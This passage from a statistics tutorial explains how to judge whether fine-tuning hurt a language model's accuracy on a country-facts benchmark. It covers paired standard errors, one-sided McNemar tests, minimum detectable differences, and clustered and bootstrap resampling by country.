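If tuning made no difference, a value at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02).

The size of the loss matters as much as the p-value. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives a formula for the standard error, where b is the number of answers lost and c the number gained:

SE = √((b + c) − (c − b)² / n) / n

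In the example, the paired standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the 5-point loss has a 95% interval from 0.9 to 9.1. If the tester treated the two scores as coming from different questions, the interval would run from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 1.2, and the harm would be easy to miss. In that paper's comparisons of models before and after tuning, paired standard errors were 18% to 91% as large as unpaired ones.

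*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which checks only for harm and calculates the p-value exactly. In the example, the p-value is about 0.01. A tester should choose this version before seeing the results, and only if an improvement would not change the decision.

A test may also be too small to detect a loss that matters. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) makes this complaint about comparisons between full models and versions compressed to 4 bits, and asks researchers to state in advance the smallest difference they could detect. A rough formula for a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

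smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(d / n)

where d is the share of questions on which the two versions' results differ. In the example, d is 70/400, so the test could reliably detect a change of about 5.9 points. With 100 questions, it would take a change of nearly 12.

Some of the 70 changes may also have nothing to do with tuning, because sampling alone can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *When LLMs get significantly worse* cites accuracy differences of up to 9% in reasoning models after changes that should have had no effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a useful check, which compares two sets of replies from the same model. The procedure is faulty if it reports a "significant" difference between the base model and itself much more than 5% of the time.

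The tuned model may now give false figures in place of the 45 correct ones it lost, or it may abstain. These outcomes call for different responses, and a second table that counts false figures in the same way would distinguish them.

### Resampling by country

The p-value of 0.02 assumes that the 400 questions are independent, but they come in groups of 20 about the same country. If tuning damages what a model has retained about Germany, the model may lose several of those answers together, so 20 questions about Germany provide less evidence than 20 about different countries.

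*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for a standard error that takes such groups into account:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄))

Here s_ic is the score on question i about country c, and s̄ is the average of all scores. When comparing two models, each score is the difference between the models' scores on that question. The added term subtracts the average from each score, then multiplies the results for every pair of questions about the same country. It is large when scores on questions about the same country tend to vary together, and near zero when they don't.

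If every country has m questions and the correlation between questions about the same country is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With 20 questions per country and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.2. The interval for the effect of tuning then runs from a loss of 13.9 points to a gain of 3.9, so the harm that seemed clear could be due to chance. *evalci* reports that accounting for related replies can make standard errors more than three times as large.

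Resampling gives similar results without the formula. A computer draws 20 countries at random from the 20 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the difference between the two models on all the questions about the countries drawn, then repeats the whole process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses the same approach but resamples questions instead of countries, keeping each question together with all its paraphrases.

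Comparison questions need one more step because each involves two countries. Germany–Netherlands and Germany–Greece, for example, both depend on how the model handles Germany. The computer can draw countries as before, then weight each pair by multiplying the number of times its two countries were drawn. If Germany is drawn twice and the Netherlands three times, their pair counts six times. A pair is left out if either country isn't drawn.

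Neither method can make up for a small number of countries. A test of all 27 EU members has 351 pairs and can produce tens of thousands of replies, but it covers only 27 national averages. A tester who wants a narrower interval has to add countries outside the EU, where figures with the same definition are harder to find.
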